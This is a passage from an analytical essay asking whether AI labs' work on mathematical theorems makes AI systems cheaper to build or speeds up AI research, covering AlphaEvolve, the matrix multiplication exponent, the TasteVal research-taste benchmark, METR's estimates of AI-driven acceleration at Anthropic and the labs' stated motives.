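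Litt's interview also contains an argument for a kind of transfer. In January he thought the biggest obstacle to good mathematical research by AI was that models could not sustain work that takes a person six months, which he also saw as the obstacle to automating anything else. He expected models to produce high-quality mathematics at about the same time as they could complete software projects of that length. If he is right, a lab that gets models to sustain long tasks in mathematics will have solved much of the problem for other work too. But the lab could equally well solve it in software first, and mathematics would then benefit.

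## Whether new theorems make AI systems cheaper to build

The third route from mathematics to better AI does not depend on transfer, because a faster algorithm is useful to a lab even if the model that found it learned nothing from the work. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, so theorems about matrix multiplication are the obvious place to look for savings. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's models settled the central question about matrix multiplication. Google had already cut its training costs with algorithms written by AI, but it used a less ambitious method.

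### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced its AlphaEvolve system in May 2025. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, a user supplies a working program and a second program that scores it, for instance by timing it. The system gives Google's Gemini models a few earlier versions of the program from a database, along with their scores. The models propose edits to the code, and the system runs and scores each edited version and adds the good ones to the database for later rounds. The loop resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but AlphaEvolve edits the user's program instead of its own code.

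One of those programs chose the tile size for matrix multiplication. Chips multiply large matrices by splitting them into tiles small enough to fit in the fast memory next to the processor. The best tile size depends on the chip and on the shapes of the matrices, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on matrix shapes from real use. The rule it found made matrix multiplication 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

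The two figures imply that this routine took up little of the training time. A routine that runs 23% faster needs 1/1.23, or 81%, of its former time, a saving of 19%. If that saving amounts to 1% of the whole training run, the routine accounted for about 5% of the run. (If "23% faster" means that the running time itself fell by 23%, the share was about 4%.) Even a version that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%.

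AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power. A lab that spends $1.5 billion on training would save $15 million by cutting that cost by 1%, enough at public prices to pay for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. But a 1% gain is small compared with the usual pace of AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has been improving about sixfold a year, which is equivalent to a 1% gain every two days.

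The system also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had needed 49. Gemini's 1% saving came from a better choice of tile sizes, not from this discovery or any other theorem.

Later systems have also been used for both mathematics and code. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues let the model continue training while it works on a single problem, whereas AlphaEvolve only prompts a fixed model. Using an open model and spending a few hundred dollars per problem, they improved a bound in a question of Erdős's and produced code for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. Because the same search works on both, a lab that wants faster code can search for it directly, without working on mathematics first.

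### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices with n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks of a larger matrix, then to blocks within those blocks, reduces the count to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach.

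Decades of work lowered the best upper bound on ω to 2.371339. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to lower it to 2.371177. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) cites this figure as the last record before OpenAI's. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the improvement would save less than 0.2% of the work, other things being equal. In October, OpenAI used a different approach to lower the bound to 9/4, and in November it proved that no method can do better.

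The largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has a width of 16,384, so that is a realistic value of n for multiplying two n × n matrices. At that size, the schoolbook method needs n³/n^(9/4) = n^(3/4), or about 1,400, times as many multiplications as a method that takes exactly n^(9/4). If a lab could achieve that saving, AI would be much cheaper to build.

But ω describes only how the work grows with n. A method with the exponent 9/4 takes C × n^(9/4) steps for some constant C, and the exponent is the same whether C is 2 or a billion. The new method wins when C × n^(9/4) is less than n³, which happens when n is greater than C^(4/3):

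| Constant C | Side above which the new method wins | Storage for one matrix of that side, at 2 bytes a number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 464 | 0.4 megabytes |
| 10,000 | about 215,000 | 93 gigabytes |
| 1 million | 100 million | 20,000 terabytes |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 2 trillion terabytes |

For a matrix of side 16,384, the method saves computation only if C is below about 1,400. *The Meaning of Omega* (2011) says that ω has no immediate practical relevance because of this trade-off with the hidden constant. The methods behind the earlier records had the same weakness. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), nobody intended the "laser method", the main tool for lowering the exponent, to be practical.

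### How large the constant is

OpenAI's October proof showed that suitable algorithms must exist but did not construct one, so it gave no constant. Rafael Pass, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, published an explicit algorithm four weeks later. He had used OpenAI's Codex, running Astra, to study the proof and explore possible constructions.

Pass starts from a trick for multiplying a polynomial A by several others, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. He multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, then shifts these products and adds them up. Everything cancels except a first and a last term. The first term is the product of A and P₁, and the other products follow from it by subtraction, so c multiplications give c + 1 products. The cancellation also leaves a run of empty positions in the total, with room for part of one more product. In all, c multiplications yield c + 2 results, but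 the inputs are slightly longer.

Repeating the trick many times, and then converting the result from polynomials to matrices, gives a method with any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 4 this is 2.56. For c = 10 it is 2.37, slightly below AlphaEvolve's record. It approaches 9/4 as c grows, but no algorithm in this family reaches it, and the closer an algorithm gets, the larger its constant becomes.

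Pass gives no figure for the constants, which he calls "enormous", but the inequalities in the proof can be used to estimate their size. The savings multiply when the algorithm applies the trick in many separate variables at once, but each round of the construction adds overhead, including a factor of 64. With c = 4, the most favourable choice, the savings exceed the overhead only if there are at least 74 variables. The algorithm then has to handle about 10^56 products together, and the matrices need a side of at least the square of that number, or about 10^112. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Pass was aiming for a short proof, so a more economical design may well exist, but it would have to lower the threshold by more than a hundred orders of magnitude before a lab could use it.

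The November result limits how far any future method could reduce the number of multiplications and divisions in matrix multiplication. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, it shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 of these operations for every n, even if additions are not counted. For n = 16,384, that is about 1.5 billion, against 4.4 trillion for the schoolbook method, so no exact method can reduce the count by more than about 2,900-fold. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2, which would have allowed a reduction of around 16,000-fold. Maier concludes that the theorem would not change practical computing.

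### Operations are not running time

Even a method with a small constant could run slowly. Modern chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, and Strassen's method and its descendants need many extra additions and temporary matrices, which have to be stored and fetched. FlashAttention, a widely used routine that Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, makes the opposite tradeoff, repeating some arithmetic to avoid moving intermediate results in and out of slow memory. This makes it several times faster.

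GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026) reports that a recent method from ETH Zurich does dozens of multiplications for every one it replaces, yet runs up to 83 times faster than the standard high-precision routine on an Nvidia B300. It is faster because it uses the part of the chip built for four-bit numbers. GeekRadar illustrates the principle with a very old theorem, that the remainders left after dividing by 3, 5 and 7 are enough to identify any whole number below 105. Mathematics greatly reduced computing time here, but engineers who relied on a theorem about the smallest number of multiplications would have looked for the wrong kind of method. The method mainly helps scientific computing, since AI training already uses low-precision numbers.

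Low precision creates another difficulty for fast matrix multiplication. Strassen-like methods add and subtract blocks before multiplying them, and rounding errors grow at each level of recursion. A scientist working with 64-bit numbers can often tolerate this, but a lab training a model with 8-bit numbers has little accuracy to spare. Pass's algorithm avoids rounding by using whole numbers throughout, so its intermediate numbers are longer than the inputs.

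### Galactic algorithms

Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it beats the alternatives only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Pass uses the word for the 9/4 algorithm. Two other results from OpenAI's October release have the same problem for a different reason. They concern the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and multiplying very large whole numbers. Since the 1960s, the fastest methods for computing the Fourier transform of n data points had needed time proportional to n log n.

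*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new running time as n times log n raised to the power 0.999..., "give or take some 9's". With about a dozen nines, the saving on a list of a trillion numbers would be about one operation in a trillion, even if the new methods had no larger constant than the old. The saving is this small because the exponent barely fell, whereas in matrix multiplication the exponent fell a long way but the constant cancels the benefit.

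These theorems still matter to theorists because they show that a supposed barrier does not exist, and they are evidence of what the models can do. But solving an extraordinarily hard problem need not save any computing power. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected a proof that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling P ≠ NP, the best-known problem in theoretical computer science, yet he knew of no direct practical implications of the October release.

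### Where the savings have come from

Building an AI system of a given ability has become much cheaper, and labs credit algorithms for much of the drop in cost. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates of training compute have usually been too high.

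"Algorithmic progress" has a much broader meaning here than in Strassen's field. It covers anything that gets more ability out of the same computing power, including better data, network designs and reinforcement learning. Researchers usually find these improvements by experiment. Kaplan adds that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that the research doesn't consist mainly of proofs.

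In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace gains in training efficiency to particular inventions by training models with and without them. An earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, of which they could account for 6,930-fold. Most of that came from replacing LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's inventors supported it with translation experiments. No theorem showed that it would work better, and small experiments understated its advantage, which grows with the size of the model.

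Mathematics has helped make AI systems cheaper to build in a few cases. In *Tensor Programs V*, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues (2022) started from a theory of how neural networks behave as their layers become infinitely wide. They used it to derive rules for transferring settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, from a small model to a large one. Without such rules, labs would have to tune the large model itself or guess. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the larger model.

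This is the best precedent for the third route, because a mathematical argument made training cheaper at realistic sizes. But the mathematics was about neural networks from the start, and the researchers still had to run experiments to test whether a theory of infinitely wide networks held for finite ones. FlashAttention similarly combined exact reasoning about an algorithm with measurements on a chip. Nobody has worked out what share of the sixfold annual improvement comes from arguments of this kind, but the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues implies that it is small compared with the share from experiments.

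That record comes from a period when proofs were expensive and few people could write them. A lab that can get a theorem for $200 might try to answer many questions about training that no mathematician had time for. Even a high failure rate would be tolerable, because the lab can check for a speedup by running the new code and timing it, which is nearly as easy as checking a proof.

### Whether labs are looking for practical algorithms

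After OpenAI's August results, a commentator who posts as Tenobrus wondered why labs had not already put significant effort into finding new algorithms that save time on problems of ordinary size. Such algorithms seemed to be within reach of the models of the time and could have brought immediate benefits, even outside machine learning.

Some of this work has begun. Google has used AlphaEvolve's tile rule in training Gemini since at least 2025. Tenobrus, citing Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, reported that Astra was behind some of the company's recent efficiency gains. Anthropic tests its models on the same kind of work by having them speed up training code. All these efforts target code and chips, and the labs judge the results by measuring speed.

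A company that wanted theorems to make training cheaper would ask about optimisation methods, low-precision arithmetic, memory traffic and the choice of training data. The mathematics that labs publish looks quite different. OpenAI's August list includes sphere packing, non-sofic groups and Connes's rigidity conjecture. The October release does include algorithms, but those for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform save nothing at any size a lab would use. Many of the other results are proofs that something cannot be done efficiently. Such proofs can stop engineers from wasting time, but they don't make programs faster.

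The published record is a biased sample, because a lab that found a theorem that saved 10% of its training bill would have good reason to keep it secret and publish only the mathematics it was willing to give away. Labs could therefore be hiding extensive work on useful algorithms, but that would not explain why OpenAI also put ten thousand agents to work on fluid flow.

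## Whether skill at proofs becomes skill at AI research

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort kept ten thousand agents working on one question for almost four days, and a lab that wants AI to do its research will have to manage similar projects. This similarity is the basis for the fourth route from mathematics to better AI, the idea that a system able to do mathematical research will soon be able to do AI research too. But only some kinds of work in AI research resemble proving a theorem.

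### The steps of AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a small research project. A researcher starts with about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million on which to train a small language model. German and Mandarin are plentiful, but there are only 12 million tokens of Zulu. A fixed program trains the model, and the score is the model's average error in predicting good-quality text, with every language counting equally. The researcher must choose a question, such as whether to repeat the scarce Zulu pages or to filter out more spam. Then someone must design an experiment, write the code, run it on a chip for some hours and interpret the score.

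Writing the code is the step of AI research most like proving, and in Lean, writing a proof is writing code. AI has also taken over this step more completely than any other.

Designing an experiment is somewhat like planning a proof, since a researcher learns something from a well-chosen lemma or test case whichever way it turns out. When Claude's subagents worked on the zeta function, they had to try each argument on a function for which the Riemann hypothesis is false, much as an experimental scientist would use a control.

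Proving theorems has no real counterpart to running an experiment in AI research. Claude could try 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis for the price of the tokens, but testing an idea about training usually takes hours or weeks on chips. Better reasoning does not make a training run finish sooner. It can only help a researcher choose better experiments, or predict some results well enough to skip running them.

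Interpreting results also differs, because Lean's check of a proof is final, whereas the score from a training run is noisy. The same experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices) gives a slightly different score. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, and a model could prove many theorems without needing to.

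The remaining step is choosing the question, which depends most on research taste. Models got little practice at this in the year's mathematics, since people chose most of the problems.

### Pachocki's claim

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the most direct statement of the fourth route in a podcast interview about six months before the company's September deadline for a research intern. He said there is "a definite transfer from mathematical reasoning to AI research" (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). The reason he gave was that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or came from other theoretical fields.

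This is weak evidence about models. People who complete a mathematics degree were probably able and persistent before they began it, and labs may prefer to hire them for that reason. They also spend years learning how neural networks behave before they become good AI researchers. A model trained on proofs might acquire the reasoning and still lack that experience.

Pachocki made a better argument a few minutes later, when the interviewer asked about tasks that are hard to grade. Suppose a well-defined problem takes a year to solve. Everyone will recognise success at the end, but what to do on the first day and whether the first month's work has helped are open-ended questions. A model that learns to solve such problems must learn to judge partial progress, and AI research requires the same judgment. If this is right, frontier mathematics offers training that competition problems, which take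 hours, do not. However, Pachocki was talking about both mathematics and coding, so his argument, like Litt's about long tasks, applies equally to software.

He also distinguished a research intern from a fully automated researcher by how long each can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. He did not expect any system in 2026 to make progress when told only to improve a model or solve alignment. Mathematics can give a model practice at working alone for a long time, but it is less useful for learning to follow vague instructions, because a conjecture is a very precise instruction.

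OpenAI's August results prompted a similar claim about the company as a whole. Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher, speculated that OpenAI might be in an increasingly strong position in AI research because its work on reinforcement learning, test-time compute and proofs would carry over. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it would not, and that Anthropic's specialities mattered at least as much and probably more. But he does not think AI research is out of reach of models trained on checkable tasks, because he argues that much of it can be verified. For example, it is easy to check whether a program runs faster, and labs have many other measures that a model can try to improve.

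Shavit and Mowshowitz therefore both expect practice on tasks with checkable results to help models do AI research, but they disagree about which tasks are best. Shavit's view holds only if hard reasoning is what models most lack, whatever subject they learn it from. Mowshowitz's argument favors training models on AI research itself, since making a training program faster is AI research and the result can be checked.

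### Where there is no checker

A more basic objection is that the checkable part of AI research may be the easy part. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but if that research is largely open-ended, proving a run of famous theorems is a poor guide to how close automation is.

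Software shows a similar divide. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The forecast covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, the task length is more like hours or days.

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment that can't be checked automatically. In its TASTE benchmark, a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers on 77% of its 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. Guessing would score 50% on average, but with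 only 92 pairs the score would typically vary by about five points in either direction, so 60% is only just distinguishable from chance.

Fable is much better at proofs than at judging research proposals. After OpenAI released its ten theorems in August, Levent Alpöge gave the same problems to Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within about a day. So a model can solve research problems in mathematics even though its judgment of research proposals is barely better than chance. The benchmark's answers are researchers' opinions, though, and a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their ratings predicted a colleague's preference only 53% of the time.

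### Measuring experimental taste

TasteVal compares models with experts by results instead of opinions. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each model a fixed research problem and let it design experiments and draw conclusions, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. This separates taste from programming skill. The eight tasks included choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours in all.

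The researchers also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the better or best attempt became the standard for that task. A model's taste is then

compute multiplier = (computing the expert needed to reach a score) / (computing the model needed to reach it)

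If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | – |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

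The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every 3 months since. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than the figure for any one model. When they measured the quality of the final result and ignored how much computing it took, the doubling time stayed at 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have become much quicker at matching an expert, but their final results have improved more slowly.

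OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the company's first full reasoning model and was much better than earlier models at competition mathematics. Its multiplier, however, matches what a 14-month doubling time predicts from GPT-4's score a year and a half earlier. If skill at competition mathematics readily became skill at AI research, o1 should have scored above that trend. Older models like o1 often got one solution working and then only adjusted its settings. The faster growth since December 2025 coincides with the arrival of models that can do research mathematics, but programming agents also improved sharply over those months, so the timing cannot separate the effects of the two.

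#### New ideas and missing scores

Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The better submissions mostly combined published methods. The human experts did no better. The model classified 20% of their submissions as tuning a known recipe, 72% as combining known parts and 8% as modifying a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

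Some of the year's theorems, including OpenAI's results on sphere packing and groups, also came from combining published ideas. Wide reading and skill at combining known ideas would help in both fields, and a model could use them in AI research before it had much taste of its own.

TasteVal's tasks are also unusual in that a researcher can see a reliable score after every experiment. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and gave models only a description of the goal. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the lower figures understate how models would compare with people under the same conditions. Still, the drops are consistent with the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe. The older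 model's multiplier fell by at least as large a share as the newer one's, so this small experiment gives no sign that the gap is growing.

#### Thinking in place of experiments

In mathematics, models mostly practise long reasoning, which could be valuable in AI research if it saved computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by making Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while an experiment ran, instead of sitting idle, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model read more widely, often made numerical predictions of results and wrote down conditions for abandoning a run. It became 1.38 times as efficient with computing, but the total cost was 53% higher. The interval for the efficiency ratio, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

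In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the scores of earlier experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming that the last score will repeat and the highest accuracy that random noise allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by late 2030. Prediction is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier is growing, and labs will probably have to keep running most of their experiments for some time.

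TasteVal does not test the choice of problem, and its tasks use far less computing power than those at a leading lab. Its results may also understate the models' ability. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, so a lab could give the model many more tries for the same money.

### How much AI is speeding up the labs

If skill at proofs were already turning into skill at AI research, the labs' own progress should be getting faster, and at Anthropic it is. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises work by the evaluation group METR, which had staff at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities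 Index, which combines many tests into a single score.

Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is weaker evidence about open-ended work.

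Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration came to only 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier models scored too low on the index, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

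Anthropic's own statements were more cautious. In the public version of its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic uses the factor of two in its safety policy to define a dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed this early-warning threshold.

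The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that Anthropic released with the model in September, also includes an assessment by METR (2026), which asked whether the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR tested the model on five tasks over ten working days. One was a low-cost version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested how well the model could judge conceptual arguments. METR sought evidence about AI research in general and did not set out to verify whether the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy.

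OpenAI and Anthropic publish different measures, so their progress is hard to compare. OpenAI reports that its agents do 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday, which measures how much work they do rather than how fast the models improve. In September, OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures because research has many possible bottlenecks. In November, it also began reporting its own capabilities index, but still described its agents' performance as uneven.

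#### From faster researchers to faster progress

If progress in AI capabilities has doubled in speed, that implies researchers have become more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities improve through better software, at a rate s, and more training compute, at a rate c. To double the total rate while c stays the same, software must improve at a rate of 2(s + c) − c, which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. If compute used to contribute half as much as software, software must improve 2.5 times as fast, and if it contributed equally, 3 times. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

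Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments). With the same chips, doubling the pace takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra puts the present figure at around 10, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

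Under this formula, a model whose reasoning makes researchers four times as productive only doubles the pace of software progress if the computing power for experiments stays the same. Better experimental taste lets a lab learn more from that computing power. Halving the computing needed for each finding has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

Any steps that AI cannot do also become more important. Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures into an economic model of AI research and found that progress would sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI directed every experiment and the lab spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of the budget still went to people, progress would not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. So a model that is excellent at proofs and code would bring much less of the benefit if people still had to choose its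 questions.

#### The AI Futures Project's estimate

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, concludes from METR's findings that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the 1.72 that results from counting 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

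They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, a lab will probably have AI researchers in 2027 that it would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Their simple projection of research taste gives July or September 2027, and their projection of how much faster staff say they work gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date was February 2027.

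These forecasts all depend heavily on one redacted report about one company. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Neither METR's estimate nor the forecasts derived from it isolates the effect of mathematics, so Anthropic's progress could have doubled in speed whether or not training on proofs contributed.

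### Mathematics or code

Programming also offers verifiable rewards, and AI researchers spend much of their time writing code. When the interviewer asked Pachocki whether OpenAI was on schedule for its research intern, he pointed first to the "explosive" growth of coding tools and then to the progress in mathematics. Mathematics does have an advantage in checking, though, because a program can pass every test and still be badly designed.

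Forecasters also track progress in coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried several ways to predict when a lab would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Their preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. They measure the speed-up minus one, so going from 1.5 to 2 times as fast counts as one doubling, and going from 2 to 3 times as fast counts as another. Mathematical ability does not appear as a separate quantity.

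The labs' different histories allow a rough test. If mathematics were the main route to automated research, the labs strongest at proofs should also be ahead in automating research. In spring 2026, OpenAI had the most prominent mathematical results, and Google had the best-documented system for training on proofs. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Yet when the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tested agents on scientific tasks that spring, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 58.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at less than half the cost per problem, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.6%.

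TasteVal supports the same conclusion. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose model line produced the ten theorems in August. A lab could therefore lead in these tests of research without first leading in published mathematics, which is evidence against the idea that proofs are the main route to skill at AI research.

The comparison does not show that mathematics was useless, because no lab trained on code alone. It covers three companies that also differ in their data, computing power and staff, and the margins are small. In TasteVal the coding agent was a Claude model, which may have worked better with another Claude model than with a rival's model. The tests also used released models, while OpenAI's most impressive proofs after August came from an internal one. Fable's five solutions suggest that Anthropic was closer to OpenAI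 in mathematics than the two companies' announcements implied.

The comparison became less informative later in the year. By November a Claude model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Anthropic was no longer an example of a lab that was good at code and ordinary at mathematics. Its success also raises the possibility that skill at programming becomes skill at mathematics. Coordinating dozens of subagents on the zeta function required much the same management as a large programming project. If practice at such projects made the proof possible, a lab could have become good at both by training on code.

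## What the labs say about their motives, and the rival explanations

People at the labs have often explained why they work on mathematics, and most of their reasons are unrelated to automating AI research. Their statements are the most direct evidence on the fourth premise of the self-improvement explanation, that labs believe mathematics helps AI improve AI and that they act on this belief. Outsiders can also look at who started each project, what it cost, and whether another motive explains it better.

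### The labs' own reasons

In spring 2026 an interviewer asked Jakub Pachocki how progress in mathematics and physics contributes to AI research. According to The Transcript Desk, he answered that mathematics had mainly served OpenAI as "a general North Star for improving the technology". It is easier to tell whether a model has solved a math problem than whether it has written good software, and a problem of any difficulty can have a definite answer. When models could do simple problems but not Olympiad ones, OpenAI's researchers could see exactly what to work on next.

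Pachocki said that this role was changing, because the models had reached research-level mathematics and OpenAI now cared more about how useful the next ones would be in the real world. He then made his remark about transfer to AI research, as a reason to keep measuring progress in mathematics. So he did connect mathematics with AI research, but as a secondary reason for work he had already justified as a way to measure progress.

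Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, also of OpenAI, gave a different reason on the company's podcast. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports that Bubeck thinks a generally intelligent system must reason consistently for a long time and repair its own mistakes, and that proofs demand both. He compared this with school, where students learn mathematics to practice logical thinking, though few will ever write proofs. He measures progress in "AGI time", the length of human thinking that a model can simulate. Models had gone from minutes to as much as a week in the two years before the podcast, and the next target was weeks and months. Bubeck expects biology and materials science to benefit. He and Ryu also spoke of building an "automated researcher". Such a system could work on AI as well as on other sciences, but The Decoder's account does not mention AI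 research.

OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad team treated mathematics as a test of general methods. Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that he and Alexander Wei had spent years on systems that could each play only one game, such as poker or Diplomacy, and that AI was now moving too fast for such narrow work to be a good use of time. OpenAI had already used the Olympiad methods in other systems or planned to. This is good evidence that a lab reuses what it learns from mathematics, but Brown did not say that the other systems would do AI research.

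Official announcements are vaguer. In its post on the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI says it wanted to evaluate its new model, that it aims to help scientists, and that the world should know how fast AI is progressing. It also promises to use what it learns from the model to "guide and pace" further advances, so where it discusses AI development, it gives a reason for caution. Anthropic presented its result on the zeta function as the latest example of how fast AI mathematics is progressing. In Axios' *AI is changing math*, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown describes much of science as "a combination of engineering plus mathematics" and predicts that models could become once-in-a-generation scientists in some fields within a year.

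Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaProof treats mathematics as the epitome of complex reasoning. DeepSeek's paper on grading proofs calls mathematics an important testbed for AI and says it could also affect scientific research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, took OpenAI's August theorems as evidence that the singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, had arrived. Musk was commenting on a competitor's model, so his remark does not explain xAI's own work.

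| Speaker | Main reason given | Mentions AI improving AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, OpenAI | a measurable target for improving models | yes, as a secondary reason |
| Bubeck and Ryu, OpenAI | practice in long, error-free reasoning | no, but they mention an "automated researcher" |
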